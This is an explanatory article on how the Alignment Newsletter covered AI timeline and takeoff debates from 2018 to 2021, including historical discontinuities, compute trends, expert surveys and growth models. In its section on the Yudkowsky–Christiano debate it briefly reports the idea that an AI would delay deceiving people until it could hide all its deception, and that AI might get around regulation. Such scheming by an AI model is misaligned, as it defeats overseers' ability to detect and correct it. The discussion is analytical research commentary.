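# How the Alignment Newsletter covered AI forecasting and takeoff debates, 2018 to 2021

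## The newsletter and the two questions it followed

The Alignment Newsletter was a roughly weekly email digest of research on AI alignment, the field that studies how to build AI systems that do what people want. Rohin Shah started it in 2018 as a PhD student at the University of California, Berkeley, and wrote most of it. A typical item paired a summary of a paper, report or blog post with a signed opinion. Most items were technical, but some dealt with the future of AI, and two questions recurred in those. The first was when AI would become powerful enough to transform the world, and the second was whether it would reach that point suddenly or gradually enough for people to see it happening.

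### From seminar email to public digest

The newsletter began at a seminar of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at Berkeley, where someone suggested that members take turns collecting new papers for one another. Shah already wrote summaries for private use and offered to do the whole job. After a little under two months of internal emails, Shah made the digest public. The first issue went out on 9 April 2018 to Shah and one test recipient (Shah, 2019, *Alignment newsletter one year retrospective*).

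A year later the newsletter had 889 subscribers. Shah estimated that even if most researchers in AI safety and AI policy had signed up, they would account for only 100 to 200 of them. To learn about the rest, Shah picked 25 subscribers at random. Six were researchers with no publicly obvious interest in catastrophic risk from AI, and Shah could not easily identify another five.

*Alignment newsletter three year retrospective* (Shah, 2021) reports that the list had grown to 2,443 subscribers by April 2021. The share who opened a given issue had dropped from just over half to about 39%, but the number who did had roughly doubled, from 450 to 950. Growth then slowed. The EA Forum's *Alignment Newsletter* entry lists over 2,600 subscribers in May 2022, by which time Shah had moved to the AI company DeepMind. Issue #173, dated 21 July 2022, is the latest in Shah's *Alignment Newsletter Podcast*,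 the audio edition that Robert Miles recorded.

Richard Ngo joined Shah in writing the newsletter in September 2018, and Dan Hendrycks followed soon after. A year later, CHAI's *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019) announced eight active summarizers, a formal application process and the option of pay. It also named Georg Arndt as the new publisher. The larger team worked for a while, but by the spring of 2021 more than half of the nine possible contributors had stopped writing summaries and the others wrote them only occasionally. Shah did not mind, because the digest was by then becoming "a newsletter about my views".

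### Whose opinion is it?

Issues open with highlights, the items that Shah most wanted researchers to know about. The remaining items follow under subject headings, including a recurring "Forecasting" section. That section leaves out some forecasting work, because the most important often went into the highlights. Shah devoted a few issues to one work each. All of #121, *Forecasting transformative AI timelines using biological anchors* (2020), covers a draft report by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy.

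Once the newsletter had several contributors, each item needed labels showing who wrote what, and anyone who quotes it has to check them. The first highlight in issue #105, for example, is a study by David Roodman of economic growth since 10,000 BCE, in which extrapolating the historical trend leads to infinite output around 2047. The summary is labelled "summarized by Nicholas" and is followed by two opinions. Nicholas found the results surprising and remained confused about what to conclude, since an ordinary exponential fits the past 70 years quite well. Shah concluded that the explosive growth described in arguments about AI risk is plausible, "despite how crazy it initially sounds". A reader who mistook Nicholas's opinion for Shah's would wrongly record Shah as undecided.

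The early issues need a different rule for attribution because they have no "summarized by" label on Shah's own summaries. A blank in the underlying database meant that Shah wrote the summary. Before other writers joined, the comments appear under the heading "My opinion".

### What got in and what stayed out

In 2019 Shah still thought it would be nice if the newsletter's spreadsheet, which lists every item sent out, became a fairly comprehensive database of the safety literature. But it held nothing from before 2018, and Shah often skipped good work in agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised reasoners, because it was hard to follow.

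Two years later, Shah distinguished between summaries that advertise a paper and summaries that explain it, and had moved towards explaining. An advertisement states the problem and the result, so that readers can decide whether to open the paper. An explanation, which takes more space, also gives the insight that produced the result, so that readers don't need to open the paper. Each issue also covered fewer works, even though the field was producing more, because Shah had become more opinionated about what alignment researchers needed to know and selected more strictly.

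The choice of works had also become more personal. Shah acknowledged selecting articles partly "based on how much they agree with my understanding", and expected that other researchers would have picked quite a different set, especially of academic papers. This was because Shah's views had settled soon after the first retrospective. In 2021 Shah still stood by a conversation from August 2019, but doubted that a conversation from August 2018 would have held up for even a year. Shah's mind was changing every couple of months when the first year's opinions were written, but by 2020 Shah was filling in the details of a framework.

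That framework favored a gradual takeoff. In the August 2019 conversation, one of the four interviews in issue #80, Shah called a gradual takeoff much more likely than a discontinuous one. If work that agreed with Shah's outlook was more likely to be included, later issues probably under-represent people who expected a discontinuous one. In 2019, Shah also saw a risk that a belief might spread just because it had appeared in the newsletter, which nearly everyone in the field read. Shah thought the most likely example was "my general opposition to the Bostrom/Yudkowsky paradigm", meaning the older case for AI risk made by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Shah was not very worried, because that paradigm still had many adherents.

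Shah decided at the outset to keep strong criticism out of the public version of the newsletter, though CHAI had a private version that included it. The main reason was that Shah expected to think better of a disappointing paper about 90% of the time after talking with its authors. Shah also wanted to give space to opposing views and avoid alienating people. A mild reservation in a public issue may therefore reflect a stronger one. Readers did little to correct the record, at least in the first year, when Shah received a comment on the content perhaps once every three or four weeks.

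In 2021, Shah advised readers not to treat the newsletter as an evaluation of anyone's work. Shah chose items for what alignment researchers would gain from knowing the ideas, which can be very different from how much good the work does, and often misjudged importance even by Shah's own standards. A forecasting paper's absence is therefore almost no evidence about its quality. The newsletter is a weak survey of what the field believed, but much better evidence of what one well-read researcher thought at a known date, and why.

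### Timelines and takeoff

*Timelines* are estimates of when AI will reach a given level of ability. People usually state them as the probability that such AI will exist by a given year, and the median is the year when that probability reaches 50%.

An estimate of when AI will arrive means little until its author specifies the kind of AI. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is an AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. *Transformative AI* (TAI) is AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. A system far better than people at some tasks and worse at others might transform the economy without being AGI, so a date for TAI is not necessarily a date for AGI.

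*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from modest to overwhelming influence on the world. In a *gradual takeoff*, somewhat weaker systems have already changed the world before the strongest ones arrive. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher and the best-known advocate of this view, calls it "slow", and others say "continuous". *Thomas Larsen's Shortform* restates Christiano's test as whether GDP doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. The word "slow" can mislead, because doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, which is fast by ordinary standards. Larsen considers the test arbitrary and complains that people use the word to bring in other assumptions, such as that a slow takeoff makes alignment much easier. The definition covers only the order in which systems and their effects arrive, so claims about safety need a separate argument.

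A *discontinuity* is a jump in some measure of progress far above its past trend. The research group AI Impacts measures these jumps by how many years of progress at the previous rate happen at once. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of at least 100 years large.

An example shows how the two questions differ. Suppose Ana and Ben both expect AGI in 2050, and both measure progress by the share of intellectual tasks that AI can do as well as a skilled person.

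| Year | Ana's forecast | Ben's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5% | 5% |
| 2030 | 15% | 6% |
| 2040 | 45% | 7% |
| 2049 | 95% | 8% |
| 2050 | 100% | 100% |

Ana and Ben give the same timeline but disagree about takeoff. Ana expects machines to handle nearly half of all intellectual tasks by 2040, which leaves a decade in which companies and governments live with powerful, flawed systems and see how they fail. Ben expects the world of 2049 to look much like the world of 2020. In his forecast, the share of these tasks that machines can handle rises by about a tenth of a percentage point a year for three decades and then by 92 points in one year. At the old rate those 92 points would have taken around 900 years, so the jump is a large discontinuity by AI Impacts' standard. A third forecaster, Dana, accepts Ana's curve but moves all of it fifty years later, and so agrees with Ana about takeoff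 but disagrees with both of them about timelines.

Ben's curve might not contain a true break. The essay *Continuity assumptions* contrasts a step function, which jumps, with a curve so steep that it looks like a step from a distance. Monthly figures for Ben's last year might show AI passing through 20%, 50% and 80% on the way up. The curve would then be mathematically continuous, but the takeoff would still not be gradual, because the weaker systems would have had only weeks to change anything.

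The choice of measure also matters. In #80, Shah pointed out that a count of tasks like Ana and Ben's can rise sharply while the underlying abilities improve steadily, because most tasks need the same few abilities at close to human level.

### The forecasting issues in order

The nine issues below show how the coverage developed. Their subjects are based on the titles and lead items in the full run of Shah's *Alignment Newsletter* (2018).

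| Issue | Date | Lead subject |
|---|---|---|
| #40 | January 2019 | Eric Drexler's picture of AI as a growing set of specialised services |
| #62 | Summer 2019 | Adversarial examples, inputs that trick a model into mistakes |
| #80 | January 2020 | Interviews with four researchers who were optimistic about AI safety |
| #97 | April 2020 | Whether history contains large, robust discontinuities |
| #105 | June 2020 | The long-run path of the world economy |
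| #121 | October 2020 | Cotra's biological anchors |
| #154 | Mid-2021 | What economic growth theory implies about transformative AI |
| #166 | Autumn 2021 | Holden Karnofsky's claim that this may be the most important century |
| #171 | Winter 2021–22 | Disagreements between alignment "optimists" and "pessimists" |

Each issue's title names only one of its many items, which is why #62 looks out of place. Issue numbers are also a poor guide to dates. A strictly weekly newsletter would have reached #157 by its third anniversary, but Shah had reached only #145, largely because the newsletter went fortnightly in the summer of 2019. Issue #97 can be dated more precisely than most because its lead subject is the update on historical discontinuities that Katja Grace (2020) published for AI Impacts on 13 April.

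Four of the nine issues are from 2020, and the emphasis shifts in the middle of that year. Up to #97, the lead items on AI's future are mostly about the shape of progress, while those from #105 to #154 are about growth rates and dates.

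## Would AI progress jump or grow gradually?

On 24 February 2018, about six weeks before the newsletter's first issue, Paul Christiano published "Takeoff speeds", an essay arguing that takeoff would probably be gradual. The same day, in *Will AI see sudden progress?*, Grace (2018) introduced AI Impacts' collection of arguments for a jump and noted that Christiano had had basically the same idea at the same time. The newsletter later discussed AI Impacts' historical research in #97, where it also used Christiano's definition of a gradual takeoff, and covered a long argument about his essay in #171.

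### The case against a jump

In Christiano's definition of a "slow" takeoff, world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Even that would be an upheaval, since world output currently doubles about every 25 years, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Christiano thought the real disagreement was about whether weaker AI would already have radically changed the world before powerful AGI arrived.

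The argument has two premises. The first is that a worse version of a thing is easier to build than a good version, so it is usually built earlier. The second is that a slightly worse AGI would have almost as large an impact as a good one. The argument depends mainly on the second premise, because many things have useless precursors. A bridge that is nine-tenths built, for example, carries no traffic. Christiano thought the historical record supported the argument, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

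The best counterargument Christiano knew of was the comparison between chimpanzees and humans. Their brains are similar, but only humans have science and industry. If an AI just short of AGI is like a chimp, it will be of little use, and the next improvement will have an enormous effect. Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimps for anything like the ability to do science. AI developers will select for usefulness all along, so an AI at the chimp stage should be far more useful than a chimp. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* calls this the "changing selection pressures argument" and says it had received too little scrutiny for something so influential. It also notes that Christiano's gradual takeoff is much faster than in any mainstream view, so settling the dispute probably wouldn't change much about safety work.

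AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* first looked at technology in general. Jumps worth more than about ten years of earlier progress seemed rare, and AI Impacts had verified only around five. It then considered arguments that AGI would be different. One was that software is easy to copy, so the first AGI could soon become a huge number of AGIs. But a new audio player is also easy to copy, and this causes no jump because each copy replaces a slightly worse player that people already have. Copying can amplify a jump that has some other cause. Another argument was that AI would speed up AI research, which would produce better AI, and so on. AI Impacts answered that feedback loops are common and very rarely grow fast enough to dominate the world. This reply is weaker, since few of those loops improve the thing doing the inventing.

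AI Impacts concluded that no argument it had seen justified putting the probability of a large jump above the "extremely low base rate for all technologies", though it considered the question open. Grace was uneasy that so many people who had thought about the subject disagreed, and wrote, "I am probably missing things."

Shah was already sympathetic to the view that AI would develop gradually. In January 2019, Alignment Newsletter #40 presented Drexler's comprehensive AI services, a model that Shah broadly accepted. In this model, many systems that each do a bounded task automate AI research before anyone builds a powerful general agent.

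### Ten jumps in history

By April 2020 AI Impacts had much more data. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) covered 37 technological trends (38 in the post's closing summary) and reported ten events that clearly put some measure more than a century ahead of its past trend. Neither of the two AI trends contained a substantial jump. AlexNet, the neural network often credited with starting the deep learning boom in computer vision, was only a few years ahead of the trend on ImageNet, an image-labelling contest. Progress in computer chess was so smooth that a result four years ahead of trend in 2008 stands out on the graph.

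Nicholas summarized the study for Alignment Newsletter #97 and was surprised by its finding on AlexNet. Perhaps AI Impacts' measure doesn't capture what people mean by a breakthrough, two years of earlier ImageNet results were too few to establish a trend, or researchers had credited a single event with gradual progress. Nicholas also sorted the ten jumps by cause.

| Cause, in Nicholas's view | Events |
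|---|---|
| A large and apparently misplaced effort at something nobody else was trying to do | Pyramid of Djoser; the steamship *Great Eastern*; the Paris Gun, a German long-range gun of the First World War |
| The width of the Atlantic, which acted as a threshold | First nonstop transatlantic flight; first intercontinental ballistic missile |
| A new technology, followed by more investment and faster progress | First and second transatlantic telegraph cables; nuclear weapons; high-temperature superconductors |
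| Unexplained | George Washington Bridge |

Nicholas thought the new technologies were the best guide to AGI, and could imagine a major AI breakthrough that attracted a lot of investment and made later progress much faster. Shah agreed about the comparison but pointed out that in each case something radically different had replaced the old technology: cables replaced ships, nuclear bombs replaced chemical explosives, and ceramic superconductors replaced alloys. According to Grace's figures, explosives took about a thousand years to go from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. Shah thought such a jump was unlikely if AI progress comes mainly from using more compute, but possible if deep learning stalled and researchers had to find other algorithms.

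Both of them passed over the Atlantic cases rather quickly. The Wright brothers' first aircraft could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the record average speed of an ocean liner in 1909, but it couldn't cross an ocean. Aircraft kept getting faster, but this didn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until one had the range to do it. In 1919 Alcock and Brown flew across at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. The record jumped because years of steady improvement had finally given aircraft enough range, not because a radically new technology appeared that year. AI that improves steadily with compute could produce a similar jump wherever a job requires some minimum ability.

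Shah had made nearly this point three months earlier, in Alignment Newsletter #80, in response to the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson expected intelligence to consist of many narrow tools, found one at a time. Shah replied that most tasks depend on the same few abilities, such as the ability to absorb culture, so the number of tasks AI can do can jump while those abilities improve steadily. If an AI's ability starts at 10 points and rises by 2 points a year, and a hundred tasks each need between 90 and 100 points, the AI can do none of them for forty years and all of them five years later. Shah disliked measuring progress by the number of tasks at which AI is superhuman, because that number barely changes until AI is near human level. But people pay for finished tasks, so economic output may behave more like the number of tasks than like the underlying ability. Someone who accepts Shah's model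 therefore has less reason to expect the early economic effects that Christiano's test requires.

### How common are jumps?

Nicholas also complained that AI Impacts' approach gave "no clear denominator". The case studies showed that jumps can happen, but Nicholas wanted to know how often. Grace's post does include some rates. About 32% of the trends had at least one large, clear jump, and the average trend had one per thousand years of data. About 14% of all progress came in such jumps. However, AI Impacts had picked trends partly because they looked discontinuous, so Grace treated the 32% as at best an upper bound. A random sample of technologies would have answered Nicholas's question properly, and Grace listed that as future work.

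Even with this bias, the study moved Grace towards thinking that jumps are more common than she had believed, "though still not that common". So the base rate that AI Impacts relied on in 2018 was probably somewhat too low.

Two patterns in Grace's data matter for AI, and #97 mentions neither. First, the 16 trends that measured features of products, such as the size of ships, averaged about two large jumps each, while the other 22 averaged 0.3. This fits Christiano's reply about chimps, since a measure can jump more easily when it isn't the main thing people are trying to improve. Second, jumps tend to come with changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen trends had a fairly sharp change of this kind, and in 14 of them such a change coincided with a jump. If that holds for AI, a jump would be a warning that faster progress is coming.

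AI Impacts also looked for times in history when growth failed Christiano's test. Its study, with Daniel Kokotajlo as corresponding author, applied the test to longer periods by asking whether output had ever doubled in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. According to Shah's summary in #97, it found one case between 4000 and 3000 BC and another, probable one between 10,000 and 4000 BC. Output also doubled in the three centuries after 1300 but not in the 1,200 years before. AI Impacts did not count this case because output had doubled within the 1,200 years ending in 1200 and then declined between 1100 and 1300. By this standard, the world economy has sped up abruptly before, but estimates of output in 4000 BC are too rough to put much weight on.

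### Why the answer mattered to Shah

Nicholas's summary in #97 refers readers to #62 for reasons the question affects decisions. Issue #80 shows how much Shah's own outlook depended on it. AI Impacts had interviewed Christiano, Hanson, Shah and the AI researcher Adam Gleave, all of whom were fairly optimistic about safety and thought discontinuities relatively unlikely. Shah estimated a chance of around 90% that AI would not cause an existential catastrophe, even without extra work by longtermists, who give special weight to the long-run future.

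Shah's main reason for optimism was that problems would show up in advance and researchers would fix them, because nobody wants to build an AI with the wrong goals. Shah also expected AI to become easier to interpret as it learned to use human concepts, and thought developers had little to gain from racing ahead recklessly. Shah called all three arguments "quite weak" if takeoff is discontinuous. In that case Shah put the chance of doom at 70%, but was far less certain of that number than of the others.

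Issue #80 gives no probability for a discontinuous takeoff, but the two figures set a ceiling. Call the probability *d*. Catastrophes that follow a discontinuous takeoff have a total probability of 0.7 × *d*, and this can't be larger than the 10% Shah allowed for catastrophes of every kind:

0.7 × *d* ≤ 0.10, so *d* ≤ 0.143, or about 1 in 7.

*d* reaches that ceiling only if a gradual takeoff carries no risk. If it carried a 5% risk, *d* would be about 0.077, or 1 in 13. Shah did not specify whether the 70% also assumes no extra work by longtermists. If it includes their help, the risk without it would presumably be higher and the ceiling lower. The uncertainty in the 70% itself matters more, since lowering it to 40% raises the ceiling to 1 in 4. The calculation checks whether Shah's numbers are consistent with each other, and 1 in 7 is not Shah's forecast.

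*How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* finds that a gradual takeoff is more likely to end well overall, but is not unambiguously safer. One reader of Christiano's essay had worried that in a gradual takeoff, a well-designed AI might have to compete with badly designed AIs that were already in use, and stay safe while doing so. In a sudden takeoff, a well-designed first AI would only have to outmatch humans.

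Asya Bergal reports in *Takeaways from safety by default interviews* that Shah and Gleave both felt they understood other people's views much less well than they would like.

### Yudkowsky's objections

In September 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky went through "Takeoff speeds" passage by passage and then debated it with Christiano. Yudkowsky agreed that a worse AI would come first, but disputed that a "slightly worse" AI would have "almost as much impact". He estimated that chimps have at least 95% of the brain technology that humans have, but less than 10% of the effect on the world. He also argued that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, added little to existing AI techniques and still broke the trend in Go.

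Yudkowsky also thought Christiano's answer about chimps didn't prove enough. Evolution wasn't trying to produce scientists, but this doesn't show that progress would have been smooth if it had been, and humans show that a fairly small change to a brain can make possible a huge range of new abilities. Yudkowsky has a point, because Christiano's reply only weakens an argument for a jump. Evidence that progress would be smooth has to come from elsewhere, mainly the record of other technologies.

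The Alignment Newsletter covered the debate in #171, in January 2022. Shah thought the two debaters had mostly talked past each other, so he listed the ideas behind each view separately. Several of the ideas behind the discontinuous view involve thresholds. For example, a device with 19 of its 20 parts may do nothing, and an AI that could hide only 95% of its deception would wait to deceive anyone until it could hide all of it. Regulation and bureaucracy may also keep useful AI out of the economy, so that economic output doesn't change unusually until an AI can get around them.

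One argument Shah listed for gradual progress was that a metric tends to improve smoothly when many people work hard on it. By this argument, semiconductors, which have received enormous effort, should improve more smoothly than machine translation, and machine translation more smoothly than coding assistants, which had received much less effort by 2021. Economically useful AI would first appear in poor versions, which would attract that effort. Shah's example of a poor early version was Codex, OpenAI's early coding model.

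Shah believed all of these ideas "to at least some degree" and doubted that either Yudkowsky or Christiano would strongly reject any of them. But in the same issue, commenting on a debate between Yudkowsky and Ngo, he described a larger disagreement with Yudkowsky than this suggests. Current AI systems rely on large collections of shallow rules of thumb. Shah expected these to become gradually less shallow until they amounted to the kind of planning that worried Yudkowsky, and thought Yudkowsky expected a sharper change in kind.

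Shah had argued this point in the September discussions, mostly with Rob Bensinger, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Bensinger imagined someone in 1800 learning that new physics would one day make it possible to destroy a city with a bomb, and asked what that person should have thought about whether such a bomb could destroy the whole Earth. He held that the history of boats and buildings was almost no help and that only the physics mattered. Shah preferred to start with a probability based on history, such as 5% if one technology in twenty had made a comparable leap, and revise it as details came in. "Totally new physics" would justify a large revision, but he couldn't see an equivalent for AI, since a brain did not look fundamentally different from a neural network. The same reasoning appeared in #97, where a jump needed a radically new technology.

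A commenter then challenged the 5% with a survey of 50 technologies, about 24% of which had plausibly had a big discontinuity at some point. Shah found that figure reasonable but put the probability for AI "way lower than 5%", setting aside the chance that this way of thinking was wrong. Shah argued that the jump would have to come at one particular moment, around human-level ability, and that after sixty years of work on AI, the easy discoveries were probably gone. Shah added that nobody could name something that would cause a jump, and that the one Yudkowsky had in mind was enormous, from a world much like today's to one in which everyone is dead. Shah thought smaller jumps were more likely, such as output doubling in one year before it had doubled in four, which would fail Christiano's test. The estimate of less than 5% therefore doesn't apply to that test.

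### Recognising a takeoff

AI Impacts' scale suits slow trends better than fast ones. If the best score on a test rises by 10 points a year, even a "moderate" discontinuity, ten years of progress at once, would take AI from 0 to 100. As with AlexNet, almost any advance looks continuous when the earlier trend is short and steep.

Christiano's test measures only economic output, which can lag behind AI capability. Yudkowsky expects the economy to look ordinary right up to the end, but it would also look ordinary if businesses were slow to adopt new technology. Ordinary growth is therefore only weak evidence for a sudden takeoff.

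Christiano's test for a gradual takeoff is harder to pass if powerful AI is close. Suppose world output first doubles within a single year in 2031. For the takeoff to count as gradual, output would have to double over some four-year period ending by 2030, instead of the usual 25 years. Otherwise the takeoff would count as fast, even if AI's abilities had improved steadily.

This possibility is a stronger reason not to rely on the test alone than Larsen's complaint that the test is arbitrary. Shah's optimism depended on AI systems failing visibly while they were still weak enough to correct, and that can happen while the economy grows at its usual rate.

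## Surveys, compute trends and economic growth as evidence about timelines

Shah's case for a gradual takeoff left open when it would begin, but in the same August 2019 interview he gave a very rough 50% chance of AGI within 20 years and a 30–40% chance that it would use "essentially current techniques". Alignment Newsletter #80 published these numbers alongside Robin Hanson's view that AGI is probably centuries away. The newsletter covered three kinds of evidence that might help decide between these views: surveys of experts, trends in computing, and the history of economic growth.

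### Two decades or several centuries

In #80, the 30–40% looks like a share of Shah's 50% chance of AGI by 2039, which would put the chance of AGI by then through current techniques at only 15–20%. But in the transcript, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, Shah gave 30–40% as his credence in "AGI developed in two decades by current-ish techniques". On that reading, most of his 50% depended on deep learning.

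Shah imagined developers training a system on a huge variety of tasks until it learned the broadly useful concepts that people have. Evolution, the only process known to have produced general intelligence, did something similar. Bergal pointed out that this story depends on compute growing enough. Shah conceded, "I don't have good reasons for believing that", and wondered whether to lower his numbers. He knew of a research team, the Median Group, that accepted some of his analysis but still thought AGI was extremely far off, because evolution had used so much computation. Shah thought developers could be far more efficient than evolution, but he would expect AGI later if he learned that evolution had built a lot of knowledge into babies.

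Hanson argued from the history of technology that progress in most fields is incremental, and that earlier AI booms looked much like the current one and came to little. Shah agreed with "almost all of this", which is hard to reconcile with a 50% chance of AGI by 2039. His point about thresholds may explain it. If the number of tasks AI can do stays low until shortly before AGI, a low number is weak evidence that AGI is centuries away.

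Hanson's comparison with earlier booms has aged badly. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualized revenue of $100 billion, according to Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

### What fraction of the way?

Hanson had also surveyed experts, but he asked how far their own subfields had come towards human-level AI in the past 20 years, not when it would arrive. Their answers can be converted into dates by assuming that progress continues at the same pace. A field that covered 5% of the distance in 20 years would need 400 years in total, so it would have 380 left.

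Alignment Newsletter #97 reports what this method gives for Hanson's survey and for a larger one from 2016.

| Who answered | Extrapolated date | Years from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| All respondents to the 2016 survey | 2056 | 36 |
| Respondents to the 2016 survey with at least 20 years in their field | 2162 | 142 |
| About 15 experts whom Hanson asked informally, all with at least 20 years in their field | 2392 | 372 |

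An invented example shows how experience can affect forecasts so much. Mira and Leo work on machine translation. In 2020 they agree that the field is 20% of the way to human level, with half of that progress made between 2000 and 2015 and half in the last five years. Mira joined in 2000 and has seen one percentage point of progress a year, so she expects the remaining 80 points to take 80 years, until 2100. Leo joined in 2015 and has seen two points a year, so he expects human-level AI in 2060, 40 years earlier than Mira, even though they agree about the field's progress so far.

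Bergal's *Reasons you might think human-level AI is unlikely to happen soon* gave a similar explanation of the survey results. Respondents consistently said progress had sped up recently, so a 20-year average includes a long slow period that newer researchers never saw. This can't be the whole explanation, since restricting the 2016 survey to veterans closes less than a third of the gap between 2056 and 2392. Hanson's sample was tiny, and the method is very sensitive when the fractions are small. If his experts had said 10% instead of 5%, the time remaining would have dropped from 380 years to 180.

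Bergal found that when experts were asked directly for a date, their answers depended heavily on the question's wording, for example on whether it was about human-level machine intelligence or about automating all jobs. She concluded that expert surveys probably deserve little weight.

A more recent survey supports her. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an unsolved mathematics problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026, OpenAI published its AI's solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd found that most forecasts over the previous 18 months had also been too slow. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records in predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

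Todd's own forecasts were among the faster ones. One was that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026, but they had reached 94% by September. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so many of Todd's numbers fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Mira and Leo also can't tell from the data which part of the past to extrapolate.

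Forecasters can sometimes predict a test score a year ahead. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%, but the median for Cybench was 20 percentage points too low. Success with some short-range forecasts hardly shows that forecasters can predict when AGI will arrive.

### How long could the compute trend last?

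In May 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI published "AI and Compute", a blog post about the largest AI training runs. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018) reports the post's main finding, that the compute used in these runs had doubled roughly every 3.5 months since 2012. Compute grew 300,000-fold from AlexNet to the Go program AlphaGo Zero, a pace that *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) called "astoundingly fast". Shah covered the post in issue #7, on 21 May 2018, and issues #97 and #105 refer back to it.

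The trend can't date AGI by itself, because nobody knows how much compute AGI needs. But it can show when this source of progress has to weaken, and Bergal used it that way in a talk that Shah summarized in #105. The biggest experiment of 2018 cost around $10 million, and compute was growing about 11.5-fold a year. If hardware gets no cheaper, four more years of this growth cost:

$10 million × 11.5⁴ ≈ $175 billion.

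That is close to $200 billion, or 1% of US GDP, which Bergal thought possible only if governments became really interested. So spending alone could sustain the trend only until 2022.

Cheaper hardware would not have helped for long. From around 2008, a dollar bought only about 10% more general-purpose computing each year. Chips designed for deep learning improved faster, at a rate Bergal put at no more than a tripling each year. Even at that rate, spending would have had to grow almost fourfold a year, and the price improvements would have delayed the $200 billion bill by only about three years. She also expected the gains from specialised chips to run out, because they come from rearranging a chip for one kind of work.

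Bergal was right that the trend could not last, and it may already have ended. In *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, alexlyzhov estimated that it stopped at about the time OpenAI published it. *Transformative AI and Compute* uses data on 45 systems from 2012 to mid-2021 and finds a doubling time of 6.2 months, or a little under fourfold growth a year.

It was much less clear that slower growth in compute would slow AI progress. Bergal thought better algorithms might make up the difference. Todd credits recent progress to continued gains from larger initial training runs, reinforcement learning, letting models compute for longer before they answer, and software that lets them act as agents. A forecaster who correctly predicted the slowdown in 2020, and pushed AGI back by decades because of it, would have gained little accuracy about AGI timelines.

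### Could AGI within 20 years be less than 5% likely?

In her talk, Bergal asked whether the chance of human-level AI within 20 years might be below 5%. If so, she thought, people worried about AI should put more effort into building a broad movement and into foundational research, and fewer should go into machine learning. They would also lose credibility if they kept warning of something that didn't arrive. She left the question open because her views would "vary wildly" as she collected new evidence.

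Shah did not find such a low figure very plausible. One argument for it was that deep learning can't do some essential thing, such as causal reasoning. Shah answered that such claims are almost always false, because recurrent neural networks are Turing-complete, meaning they can in principle carry out any computation. A commenter objected that a network with finite memory isn't strictly Turing-complete. A laptop isn't either, and the objection doesn't affect Shah's main point that the real question is whether training can find the right settings for a network.

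Shah agreed that this might be very hard, because networks learn the simplest way to do a task, which usually involves no general reasoning. But training on more varied and complex tasks seemed to bring them closer to it, and his latest example was GPT-3, the language model OpenAI had just released. To rule out AGI arriving soon, someone would need a fairly sophisticated estimate of how much compute will be available and a lower bound on how much AGI requires. Nobody in the discussion had such an analysis. Cotra's report, which the newsletter covered four months later, attempted one.

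This is a good argument against 5%, because it shows that the sceptics had not justified their confidence, but it gives no reason to prefer 50% to 15%.

### An economy that feeds on itself

David Roodman's study for Open Philanthropy, the lead item in #105, examined the future using gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. World output has tended to double faster and faster since 10,000 BCE, whereas exponential growth has a constant doubling time. Many economic models assume that technology is fixed or grows at a fixed rate. In Roodman's model, people can reinvest output in technology, so a larger economy improves its technology faster and then grows faster still.

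In a simplified version of such a curve, the growth rate is proportional to the size of the economy, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 40 years, the next three take 20, 10 and 5. However many doublings follow, the total never exceeds 80 years, so output becomes infinite at a definite date. Roodman's fitted curve reaches infinity near 2047.

Roodman also built a version with random variation and compared growth in each period with the model's predictions from earlier data. Growth during and just after the industrial revolution was above the 90th percentile of the predictions, while growth over the past 30 years was around the 25th. Nicholas noted that even a good model will sometimes be wrong, but it should not keep being wrong in the same direction. Long runs of fast or slow growth suggest that the model treats lasting causes as random variation, which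 probably makes its range of possible dates too narrow.

Shah expected growth to hit some limit eventually, possibly one far beyond today's economy. Nicholas's doubt about which trend to extrapolate is a reason not to rely on 2047, but Shah's conclusion that explosive growth is plausible doesn't depend on that date. Roodman's equations don't represent AI, so 2047 wouldn't be a date for AGI either.

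In a report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson asked whether AI could bring economic growth of 30% a year by 2100, about ten times the current rate. *What economic growth theory has to say about transformative AI* (Shah 2021, issue #154) summarizes the report. In one family of models, more people produce more ideas, ideas raise output, and higher output supports more people. That loop broke about a century ago, when rising incomes stopped leading to larger families. If AI can also produce ideas, the loop starts again. Most of the other growth models also predict explosive growth once AI can replace human workers.

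Davidson took three objections seriously. Growth shows no sign of accelerating now, which counts against an explosion in the next couple of decades. Physical limits, such as the time experiments take, might hold growth back. A few essential tasks that AI can't do might also hold it back. If people still have to do a twentieth of the work, in sequence and no faster than before, making everything else instantaneous speeds up the whole only twentyfold. Davidson was less impressed by the objection that ideas are getting harder to find, since the models already account for it.

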